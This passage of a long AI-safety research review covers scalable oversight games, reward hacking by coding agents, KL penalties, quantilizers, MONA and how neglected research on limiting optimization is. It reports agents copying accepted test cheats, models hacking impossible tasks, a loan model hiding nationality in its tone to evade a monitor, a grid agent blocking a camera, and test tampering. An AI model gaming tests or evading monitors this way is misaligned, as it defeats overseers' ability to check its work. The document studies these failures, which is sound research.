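| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Escape simulation | 9.4% |

Oversight appears to succeed most often in debate, but a judge who guesses would be right half the time. Success generally fell as the gap in ability between overseer and adversary widened. But overseers gained more from general ability than adversaries did in every game except the one with hidden flaws. Even there, stronger models mostly produced more flaws that worked, and those flaws were no harder to spot.

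The chance of at least one failure also grows each time developers have to repeat the process. If each generation of models has a 90% chance of successfully overseeing the next, the chance that every handover succeeds falls below half by the seventh.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, the games are simple, and the adversaries were prompted to act deceptively. Nobody trained them against the overseer, though doing so could have exposed further weaknesses. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for today's systems. The method is more useful, because developers would need it to find out how much optimization pressure an objective can safely withstand. They would probably also have to repeat the measurement for each stronger generation of models.

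### When the judge is right and systems still cheat

A good score may not be enough if systems pick up bad behaviour elsewhere. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems, each with one faulty test that only code that broke the rules could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

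Of agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats then cheated too. Agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test.

Warnings worked better than rejection when no authority had accepted the cheat. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. Only 12 cheated after an honest agent had pointed out the faulty test and the rule, and 2 cheated after a second warning. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that alignment training may partly explain the differences between models, which would be encouraging for work on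 objectives. But which models behave better may depend on the setting. Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid's experiments show that an accurate reviewer at the end of the process does not control what agents learn from each other before they reach it. Every agent was a released model that learned nothing permanent from the reviewer, so the results leave open whether training against such a reviewer would work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates in ordinary use could be very different.

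Vaid cites Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training among the evidence that hacking learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones. Lamparth and colleagues also conclude from that study that safety training can succeed on prompts like its own while misalignment persists when the model works as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the same concern about common remedies in general, which can hide misalignment until something in the context triggers it. A developer who tests a repaired model only in familiar settings could wrongly conclude that the misalignment is gone.

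Developers' own tests show progress, but hacking remains common when a task has no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

| Impossible task | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No special instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
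| Using a computer's graphical interface | Told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Opus 4.6 hacked more on the computer-use tasks when told not to hack, while Mythos Preview hacked less on both kinds of task when told the same. The newer model may have a better objective, follow instructions better, or both. The tasks were designed to be impossible, so the rates are weak evidence of how often either model cheats in normal work.

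Low rates would not prove that the problem had gone either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It also covers cases where a model reasons about how its work will be graded, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

### What would change the answer

An objective that is safe up to a known amount of optimization pressure looks achievable for tasks with an independent check. The best evidence is the gold-model experiment, in which Gao and colleagues correctly predicted the effects of much stronger selection. But such forecasts might fail with human judgments or a more capable policy. We have no comparable evidence for tasks that nobody can judge reliably, so the cautious assumption is that neither kind of safe objective is available for them yet.

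People should be more confident if researchers can forecast, on real tasks, when further optimization against a judge will start to lower quality. Researchers could measure the judge's errors under light optimization, publish the point at which they expect quality to peak, and then train well past it while human experts check the results. If the forecasts held in several fields, and for policies stronger than those used to make them, developers could set limits on optimization from such measurements. Repeating the test with adversaries trained to fool the judge would make it more convincing.

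Failed forecasts would support the view that neither kind of objective is achievable, especially if quality collapsed suddenly and without warning. So would a series of careful corrections that kept replacing one bias with another without improving the trained policy. If overseers stayed close to chance on hard tasks even as they became more capable, that would also support this view, and there would be little reason to wait for a better judge.

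Experiments alone could hardly establish that an objective is safe however strongly it is optimized, since each one tests only the optimization pressure it reaches. Even if quality kept rising through a hundredfold increase in training, it could still collapse with more. To argue convincingly that it wouldn't, researchers would also need to explain why the judge's largest errors must become rarer faster than genuinely excellent results do, and the explanation would have to hold for responses unlike any the judge has seen.

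## Whether limits work and what they cost

If every objective developers can build becomes unreliable at some level of optimization pressure, they need limits that keep systems below that level but still useful. Such limits exist for training, choosing among finished responses, and planning. Most come with a proof, but each proof covers one measurable quantity, such as the average distance from a reference policy, and a system can sometimes do harm while that quantity stays small. Researchers know less about how much these limits reduce usefulness, partly because they have tested some of them only on tasks designed to contain an exploit.

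### KL penalties and rare, enormous errors

Developers who use a KL penalty hope that the reward is accurate close to the reference policy, so that a policy that stays nearby cannot exploit large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of the true value and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. When the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with almost no more true value than the reference policy.

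The proof constructs such a policy by making huge errors slightly more common:

1. Pick a large threshold t. The reference policy almost never writes a response that scores above it.
2. Raise the total probability of those responses to c/t, where c is the desired gain in average reward, and scale down all the others to make room.
3. The average reward rises by about c or more, because something worth at least t now happens c/t of the time.
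4. The KL divergence is roughly c/t multiplied by the logarithm of how much likelier those responses have become. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases.

The table shows this for a gain of 10 points. Under the reference policy, the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case. The divergence is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

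| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 response in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 response in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the errors have a light tail, making them rarer and larger does not reduce the KL divergence needed for a given gain in proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence then allows only a small gain in proxy reward. If the errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises the true value without bound.

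The assumption of independence matters a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, the proxy scores very good and very bad responses with no error and makes moderate errors on ordinary ones. The highest scores then go to ordinary responses that the proxy overrates, so strong selection never finds the excellent ones, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

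Training would not necessarily find the policies in the proof. Kwa and colleagues expect training with a fixed penalty to increase both the reward and the divergence, so real improvement remains possible. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target. A policy can then use more severe exploits only if it cheats less often or does its honest work less well. Once the proxy reward is high, the policy loses less reward by neglecting the honest work than by cheating less often. Capping the reward would prevent this but can distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to keep a very large loss from growing.

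The scores of today's reward models may not be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored random and model-written text with two open reward models, then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The highest-scoring input they found was so improbable that training a chat model to write it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and less than 0.03 points of reward. Yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under strong optimization, which could not happen if the errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked so far.

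A quantilizer would have ruled out the policies in the table. At the lower threshold, the overrated responses become ten million times as likely, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make no response more than 100 times as likely.

### Staying close to an imitator

Both methods also depend on the reference policy. Developers would like a system to stay close to people they trust, but they can only measure its distance from a model that imitates those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a system can be close to the imitator but very far from the people. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitator, unable to rule it out, gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always takes the action is only 6.9 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the person.

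A careful imitator has to give such actions some probability in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour in its data, giving shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until something unprecedented happens and then maximizes the reward. Until then, no data can distinguish the two. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the first one's weight, so a policy can behave like the second program while diverging from the imitator by only about 14 nats in total, however long it continues. More human data barely raises the amount of divergence that is safe, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

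Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student, played by Mixtral, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, measured from how Mixtral itself would play the teacher. The agent learned to say nothing, because when both sides were silent, the student's empty replies counted as neutral and reliably earned half the maximum reward. Falling silent used most of the budget, but staying silent used very little.

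A budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent after a student said "I didn't want to bother you." Another language model rated the untrained teacher above the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent in 89%. The agents were silent at least as often in longer conversations, even though the same total budget allowed less per token. Developers should therefore set such a budget for a whole task.

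The experiment supports only the claim that an optimizer can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour no person would show, because the failure was mild and the theory concerns far more capable systems. A quantilizer that uses an imitator as its trusted distribution has a related weakness, since it can multiply the probability of actions no person would take.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it. If one of those models is accurate, a policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the person. The lowered probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. In theory these requests become rare with time, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently,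 so it is unknown how demanding it would be in practice.

### Choosing among many responses

Best-of-n sampling also limits optimization, because it makes any given response at most n times as likely as before. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore applies with n in place of 1/q. Wahi cites a bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence, which is about 8.2 nats for 10,000 responses. Both bounds hold whatever errors the reward contains, but neither determines which n a developer should use.

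Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the term "hacking threshold" for the point at which true quality peaks, and offer a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding it. The developer collects proxy scores and true scores for one sample of responses, and HedgeTune calculates the n beyond which further increases stop helping. It also works for soft selection, in which a higher score makes a response more likely to be chosen but does not guarantee it. In one test, the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about n = 50, the tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. When a proxy always conflicted with quality, the best setting was no selection.

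HedgeTune relies on a theorem that quality has at most one turning point as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose the only good responses are those between the 50th and 70th percentiles of the proxy score and those in the top 0.1%. The chance that best-of-n returns a good response is 20% for n = 1, 24% for n = 2, 4% for n = 10 and almost 100% for n = 10,000. A developer who stopped at the first peak would choose n = 2. The theorem holds for best-of-n if quality rises and falls at most once as the proxy score increases. That is a reasonable assumption for many reward models, but developers should check it.

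Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why sampling the same number of responses for every prompt is a poor way to limit optimization. Sampling more responses makes it more likely that they include a good one, but also that they include one the reward model badly overrates. The best number depends on how accurate the reward model is for the particular prompt, which a developer may have no way of knowing.

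Their alternative separates the strength of the limit from the number of candidates. It uses a sample of responses to set a cutoff score and accepts a response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. An overrated response gains much less under this rule than under a KL penalty, because its weight grows linearly above the cutoff instead of exponentially with its score. The rule is equivalent to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average ratio between new and old probabilities, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. In the heavy-tailed example, the average ratio is about 100,000 at the lower threshold and 100 million at the higher one, so this penalty would be large for policies whose KL penalty is very small.

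Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed strength of the penalty, performance stays above a minimum no matter how many candidates the system draws. That minimum still depends on the reward model's accuracy. They compared the two methods on school mathematics problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with taking a single response.

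| Size of the reward model | Best of 8,192 responses | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The comparison gives the pessimistic method an advantage, because the researchers tuned its penalty but left best-of-n at 8,192 responses. Many of the differences were also too small to be statistically significant. Even so, the limit prevented a loss where the reward model was poor, and it never reduced performance by more than one percent across 12 combinations of task and reward model. That is encouraging for problems a small model can already solve some of the time. The objection from Google DeepMind's researchers is strongest for problems where only a very rare plan succeeds, and these tests did not include any.

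### Limiting how far ahead training looks

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is the combination of short planning horizons and an overseer's approval that Google DeepMind's researchers have tested on language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it against reward hacking that takes several steps, in which an early action makes a later exploit possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because it credits each action with all the rewards that follow:

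ordinary training:  reward now + expected later rewards

MONA:  reward now + overseer's approval now

The approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence its later rewards. It still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer or to exploit the reward in a single step, for instance by writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. It could also pursue exploits for reasons from outside this stage of training.

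Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback. In the first, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. The reward for tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the task they checked. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high while its code did badly on hidden tests. MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code.

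In the second setting, the same model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and the monitor did not detect this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

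The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected that the block was in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one block and then collect the reward twice, while an agent with a horizon of one step did the task as intended. Longer horizons generally made the agent more capable and more likely to cheat. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but at least one horizon still gave good results without cheating. More accurate approval therefore allows a tighter limit at the same level of performance.

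The benefit depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the agent learned to pass the nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned. The possible designs they describe range from an overseer who predicts each step's usefulness to one who sees the whole plan carried out and scores the result, which would recreate ordinary training. Designs that use more of the outcome should earn more reward but give less protection. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid result and begins to explore this range using approval from a trained model.

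These experiments provide little evidence about how much performance MONA sacrifices, because every setting contained an exploit that made ordinary training look bad. MONA would lose performance where the final reward is accurate and the best plan looks wrong at first. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, that baffled expert players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it.

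Farquhar and colleagues advise against training today's systems with MONA, because developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They want the method ready for systems whose plans people cannot judge. But they warn against using a monitor as part of the reward in ordinary training, because a capable agent may learn to evade the monitor, as the loan model did. Developers who cannot accept even a low rate of hidden failures may therefore need MONA sooner.

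### Why developers dropped the KL penalty

Developers' choices are also evidence about the drawbacks of limiting optimization. From 2025, many recipes for training on verifiable rewards weakened the KL penalty or left it out, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo. Developers had used the penalty mainly because a learned reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text. A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem stays just as reliable when the reasoning is strange. A model that learns to reason at length also has to write text that its reference policy would almost never write, so the penalty discourages the improvement itself. The penalty also requires extra computation because the reference model has to process every training response.

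A penalty can also be hard to tune. In the teacher experiment, Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it. When they raised the penalty, the agent never started to learn. They had to build a hard cap into the model instead.

It is uncertain how much developers gain by dropping the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not change the quality at a given distance from the initial model, so a developer who stopped at the same distance would gain nothing by removing it. Any gain has to come from training further, and its size depends on the reward. New training recipes that drop the penalty usually also change the data and the update rule, so a higher benchmark score does not show how much of the improvement came from dropping the penalty. Measuring that would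 take two long training runs that differ only in the penalty, both scored on hidden tests.

It is also unclear whether reward hacking rose as a result. Agents trained on verifiable rewards do hack, as shown by the test tampering in LEGO-RL and the experiments of Hu and colleagues, but neither source measures how much of this a penalty would have prevented. A penalty would probably prevent very little hacking through easy exploits. If a model already edits its tests in 5% of attempts, doing so every time adds only 3 nats, spread over a program that may be thousands of tokens long. Learning a new way to reason could add far more, so a penalty strong enough to stop the exploit would also prevent most of the learning. A penalty should work better against exploits that the initial model would almost never try.

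The episode is therefore only weak evidence that the drawbacks of limits in general outweigh their benefits. Developers gave up a limit that held back useful learning and did little against the most common forms of cheating. MONA and pessimistic selection restrict other things, so the same developers might judge them differently.

### Whether a limit survives competition

A useful limit can still fail if developers keep loosening it. Each step may look harmless, because true quality hardly changes near its peak. On the best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.25, quality peaks at 1 when d is 2. Raising d to 2.1 increases the proxy score and lowers quality by 0.0025, which no ordinary test would detect. After 20 such steps, d is 4 and the whole gain has disappeared.

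Rare disasters give even less warning. One example is the quantilizer that would choose a one-in-a-million catastrophic action at most once in 10,000 choices. Halving q improves its proxy score but doubles that maximum risk, and ten halvings raise the maximum to about one in ten. A company whose agent makes a few hundred such choices a year could halve q a few times and would probably see no accident.

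Competition gives companies a reason to loosen their limits on optimization. If a rival loosens its limits and scores better on public benchmarks, customers can see the improvement long before anyone can tell whether its system has become more dangerous. The decline of the KL penalty fits this pattern only partly, because developers also had good technical reasons to use it less.

Some limits, however, improve results, and a company that measures true quality would want to keep them. MONA produced code that did better on hidden tests, and pessimistic selection improved a model's results despite a poor reward. Coste and colleagues found that, with a better reward model, a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization without a notable loss in performance.

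Gleave (2025), of the nonprofit FAR.AI, argues in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that safety researchers should aim for methods so good that every developer wants them. No law requires companies to use RLHF, for example, but a company without it would be at a disadvantage. Gleave considers this approach necessary because for many risks the least safe model determines how safe everyone is, developers in several countries are now close to the frontier, and international regulation is mostly absent.

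Coding agents that cheat on tests are a favourable case for this argument. Gleave notes that companies have worked hard to stop the cheating because it makes their agents less useful, although FAR.AI's engineers still run into it often. Many customers might also accept a slightly less capable model if it did not lie about whether it had finished a task, but they currently cannot compare models on this.

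The argument is weaker for failures that nobody notices. MONA lowers measured reward to prevent exploits that the developer cannot detect, so a company that used measured reward to compare training with and without MONA would choose the less safe method. Such limits are unlikely to give developers a competitive advantage unless outside tests show their benefits. Without those tests, adoption will depend on common standards or on developers willing to accept a loss.

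### Measuring safety per unit of lost performance

A public comparison could show how much each limit improves safety and how much it reduces performance. Researchers would train the same model with several strengths of each limit, using the same amount of compute each time. Some tasks would be very hard and have accurate rewards, to measure how much performance the limits take away. Others would contain planted exploits, including some that take several steps and some that the overseer is likely to miss. Researchers would then use hidden tests or experts to measure true performance and count the exploits.

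Comparing limits by how much reward hacking they prevent per point of true performance lost tends to favour weak limits, which stop the easiest exploits with little loss of performance and leave the rest. Suppose a system without limits exploits its reward on 10% of tasks. One limit reduces this to 4% and lowers true performance by 2 percentage points, while another reduces it to 1% and lowers performance by 6 points. The first prevents 3 points of hacking for each point of performance lost, and the second prevents 1.5. It is fairer to adjust both limits until they lower performance equally and then compare how much hacking remains. Including a run with an improved reward and no limit would show whether work on the objective could have achieved more.

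The researchers should then repeat the comparison with a stronger model and perhaps ten times as much training. If a limit kept exploits rare and still lowered scores on the hardest tasks by only a few points, the forecast that limits are not worth the lost performance would be wrong for that method. It would look right if most of the loss were on the hardest tasks, or if the exploits returned as training continued.

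Disasters are too rare to count in such a test, but researchers can plant a harmless exploit that the reference policy uses with a known, very small probability. They can then measure the factor by which optimization increases that probability. For a quantilizer, this factor should never exceed 1/q. For other limits, it would show how much they protect against errors that nobody has found.

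## How neglected each kind of work is

Such comparisons need researchers, and few work full time on limiting optimization. The most detailed count of who works on what is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the consultancy Arb Research. It divides the field into about 70 research agendas and covers the year to 30 November 2025. Its entry for mild optimisation lists four publications and estimates 10 to 50 full-time staff.

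| Entry in the review | Publications listed | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Mild optimisation | 4 | 10–50 |
| Post-training alignment | 16 | over 500 |
| Synthetic data for alignment | 8 | 50–150 |
| Data quality for alignment | 5 | 20–50 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 11 | 20–70 |
| Assistance games | 5 | no estimate |
| Debate | 6 | no estimate |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 4 | 2–20 |

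Most of these entries are work on objectives. Synthetic data here means critiques and preferences that AI systems write for use in training. Assistance games are mathematical models of an AI system that learns what a person wants while helping them. Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Reinforcement-learning safety includes work on both improving objectives and limiting optimization.

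The review qualifies its figure of over 500 people with "in some sense". The figure covers the post-training teams at most AI companies, which also make models more useful, so many of these people would not call themselves safety researchers. The gap in publications is much smaller than the gap in staff. Excluding reinforcement-learning safety, the entries on improving the objective list 44 publications, 11 times as many as are listed for mild optimisation.

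### How far to trust the count

Arb's team gathered more than 3,000 links from preprint servers, forums and newsletters, used language models to filter and sort them, then reviewed the results by hand. The team members are not specialists in most of the topics and spent about two hours on each entry. They used only public information and warn that they mostly capture research that is easy to write up. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the organisations listed, reported that the links to its three papers were right but the titles appeared to be invented.

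The mild optimisation entry is a poor guide to who works on limits. One of its four publications is the MONA paper. Roland Pihlakas wrote or co-wrote the other three, which concern AI systems that keep several quantities within a healthy range, as a body does with temperature and blood sugar. Jobst Heitzig, Jeremy Gillen and Michael Cohen do not appear in the entry. The review lists three of their publications under corrigibility, the study of systems that accept correction: Heitzig's paper on "soft maximization", Gillen's *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, and a paper Cohen co-wrote on the safety of imitation. It lists Cohen's work on pessimism under reinforcement-learning safety. Moving these four to the mild optimisation entry would double the number of publications in it.

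Dividing the field differently would give different numbers. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, has a heading for "Optimization pressure & failure modes" beside those for value learning and scalable oversight. A count under that heading would probably be larger, because it would include people who study how strong optimization goes wrong but don't design limits on it.

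The closest thing to a 2026 update is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which counts papers instead of people. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 as AI safety, including 457 on alignment training and 164 on scalable oversight. None of the 17 categories is for limiting optimization, so a paper on KL penalties would probably count as alignment training.

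Conference counts also miss preprints and forum posts, where much of the work on quantilizers and aspirations has appeared. The omission can be large. The conference count includes 9 papers in eight years on AI control, which aims to get useful work from systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers. Arb's review lists 22 publications on control from a single year.

### What the next person adds

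Suppose each field's progress grows with the logarithm of its staff, so that every doubling achieves the same amount however large the field already is. With N people:

progress = k · ln N

One more person adds about k/N to a field of N people, where k measures how promising the field is, meaning how much a given percentage increase in staff achieves. This comparison uses 30 people for limits, the middle of Arb's range, and 600 for objectives, which is roughly the 500 in post-training plus the low estimates for synthetic data, data quality and weak-to-strong generalization. The next person would add k/30 on limits or k/600 on objectives, each with its own k. They would therefore add more by working on limits, unless objective work is at least 20 times as promising.

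The break-even ratio changes greatly across the range of estimates:

| People counted as working on objectives | 10 people on limits | 30 people on limits | 50 people on limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (low estimates, without post-training teams) | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 220 (high estimates, without post-training teams) | 22 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| 600 (with post-training teams) | 60 | 20 | 12 |

Someone who believes that work on objectives is 10 times as promising as work on limits would recommend limits in four of these nine cases and objectives in the other five. The decision depends heavily on whether the post-training teams count, and the figure for those teams is a minimum. It also depends on how reinforcement-learning safety is classified. If that field had 70 people, the top of its range, and all of them worked on limits, there would be 120 people on limits, and the ratio of 600 people on objectives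 to people on limits would fall to 5.

If 30 more researchers chose limits and joined the original 30, the break-even ratio would drop from 20 to 10.

### People and work that the count misses

Every company that trains a model with reinforcement learning has engineers who set KL penalties, cap the size of each update and decide when to stop. If the 500 post-training staff spend a twentieth of their time on this, they add the equivalent of 25 full-time people. That would raise the number working on limits from 30 to 55 and roughly halve the break-even ratio, to about 10. Their work makes it harder for a newcomer to improve the KL penalty. It has much less effect on how neglected the theory of limits is, because engineers can choose β for one training run without learning when a quantilizer stays safe over many steps.

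Companies improve ordinary reward models for their own reasons, so a newcomer to that work is competing with everyone who does it. The relevant number is therefore 600 people, which may be too low. The newcomer's employer might also have hired somebody else for the same job. If it would have obtained 80% of the newcomer's contribution anyway, only a fifth of that contribution is extra, and work on improving the objective must be 100 times as promising as work on limiting optimization to match it.

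Companies have less commercial reason to fund oversight of work that people cannot check. Arb estimates that 2 to 20 people work on weak-to-strong generalization, fewer than it estimates for mild optimisation. If 11 people work on weak-to-strong generalization and 30 on limits, limits would have to be nearly three times as promising to be the better choice for a newcomer. At least one part of objective work may therefore be more neglected than limits, which would not be visible in a single ratio between the two families.

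The conference count suggests that a growing share of safety research happens outside the dedicated field. Its compilers searched for links to listed safety organisations and funders, and found them in 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026. They may have missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would not change the trend. They conclude that improving the relevance and quality of this outside work is a better aim than only adding researchers and papers. Someone who persuaded several university groups to report true quality as well as proxy scores might achieve more than an additional author would in either family.

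### Whether the field is small for a reason

Heitzig's group sees the small amount of work on non-maximizing designs as a missed opportunity, rather than a sign that people tried the approach and left. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* states that too few researchers pursue such designs and that AI safety research should spend considerably more effort on them. The group chose the topic for that reason, so its judgement is hardly independent.

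The decline of the KL penalty and the disappointing attempt to train aspiration-based agents give the second view some support. But by 2025 developers had not tried most other designs in a frontier system, so those designs look more like untested ideas than failed ones.

Contributors seem to come and go. The 2023 posts listed in the *Mild optimization* entry include two from AI Safety Camp, which runs short, part-time research projects. One announced SatisfIA, and the other came from a team that included Gillen. Two years later, Arb's review listed both Heitzig and Gillen under corrigibility, with papers that still concern agents that hold back or stop. They appear to have moved to a neighbouring topic without giving up work on limiting optimization. It would take little effort to ask the other contributors what they work on now and why, and their answers would help show whether they met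 an obstacle in the research or ran out of funding.

A field with few papers can also have few shared tools. A newcomer to reward modelling can download preference data, open reward models and a standard test such as RewardBench. Someone who wants to compare a quantilizer with MONA on a modern language model would first have to build most of the test. If that took the first year of a two-year grant, they would have half as much time for research, and the break-even ratio would fall from 20 to 10.

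The logarithmic formula does not account for this problem. It gives the same value to growth from one person to two as to growth from 300 to 600, although a lone researcher may have nobody to check a proof or reuse their code. Progress in a very small field may speed up at first as people join, because each person makes the next more productive. If so, it would be better to hire several people together and have the first of them build tests the others can use. Two of Pihlakas's three publications are benchmarks of this sort, though one uses simple grid worlds.

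### What kind of person is missing

A headcount gives every extra person equal weight, whatever their skills. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Wiblin in December 2025 that his team has plenty of ideas but finds it harder to put them into practice. Gemini, the company's main model, is a single set of weights that must meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including fast responses and fluency in many languages, so a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly damage something else. The team therefore has a greater need than before for people who want to "do the obvious thing and land it", and relatively less need for people who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. Shah still values research skill, partly because engineers need good evaluations to know whether a change worked.

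Google DeepMind researchers have already published MONA, which limits optimization during training. Another paper proposing a similar limit may add less than an engineer who applies one to a production model and checks what else changes. Such checks matter especially for limits that act during training, because these change the model's weights and could affect everything else the company requires of the model. Filters outside the model are easier to adjust, but they do not change what the model has learned to pursue. Outside researchers can help prepare a limit for production use. Shah advises them to spell out exactly what a company should do and why it would not harm the company's other aims, which for a limit means measuring how much it reduces performance.

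In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Shah stresses that his opinions are personal. He also belongs to a team whose plan already centres on amplified oversight, so "we know what we need to do" partly means that the team has chosen its approach. Several problems in limiting optimization still lack a solution that anyone could implement, such as how to compute Cohen's pessimistic imitator efficiently.

Shah also sees value in outside theory. Asked which external research had helped Google DeepMind most, Shah named the control work of Redwood Research, a nonprofit. The company had always planned to monitor its systems, but Redwood contributed the distinction between trusted and untrusted models and a way to compare the safety and usefulness of different protocols. A theorist working on limits on optimization could aim for something similar, perhaps a rule that lets an engineer calculate how much a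 system can safely be optimized against a given judge.

### What funders are asking for

Dickens, who reviewed the AI safety field for the think tank Rethink Priorities, focused on policy advocacy partly because many grant-makers already look for neglected technical research. Examples include recent calls for proposals from the UK AI Security Institute, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Future of Life Institute and the AI Safety Fund. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers behind recent work on debate, leads a new nonprofit called Resolution, which Reed (2026) reports is pursuing "a portfolio of neglected research bets".

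Work on improving the objective has more named backers than work on limiting optimisation. Arb's review lists five funders for assistance games, including Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, but only Google DeepMind for mild optimisation. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team has published a series on debate and a sketch of how a developer could use debate to argue that a system is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* devotes one of the three sections in its chapter on building trustworthy systems to specification and validation, which it describes as defining the system's purpose. Limits on optimisation would most naturally belong in the section on design and implementation, and the third section covers verification.

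Philanthropic funding is also concentrated. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers in the conference count, compared with 10 for the next most acknowledged philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. Researchers working on a topic that Open Philanthropy overlooks have few other sources of funding outside companies and governments.

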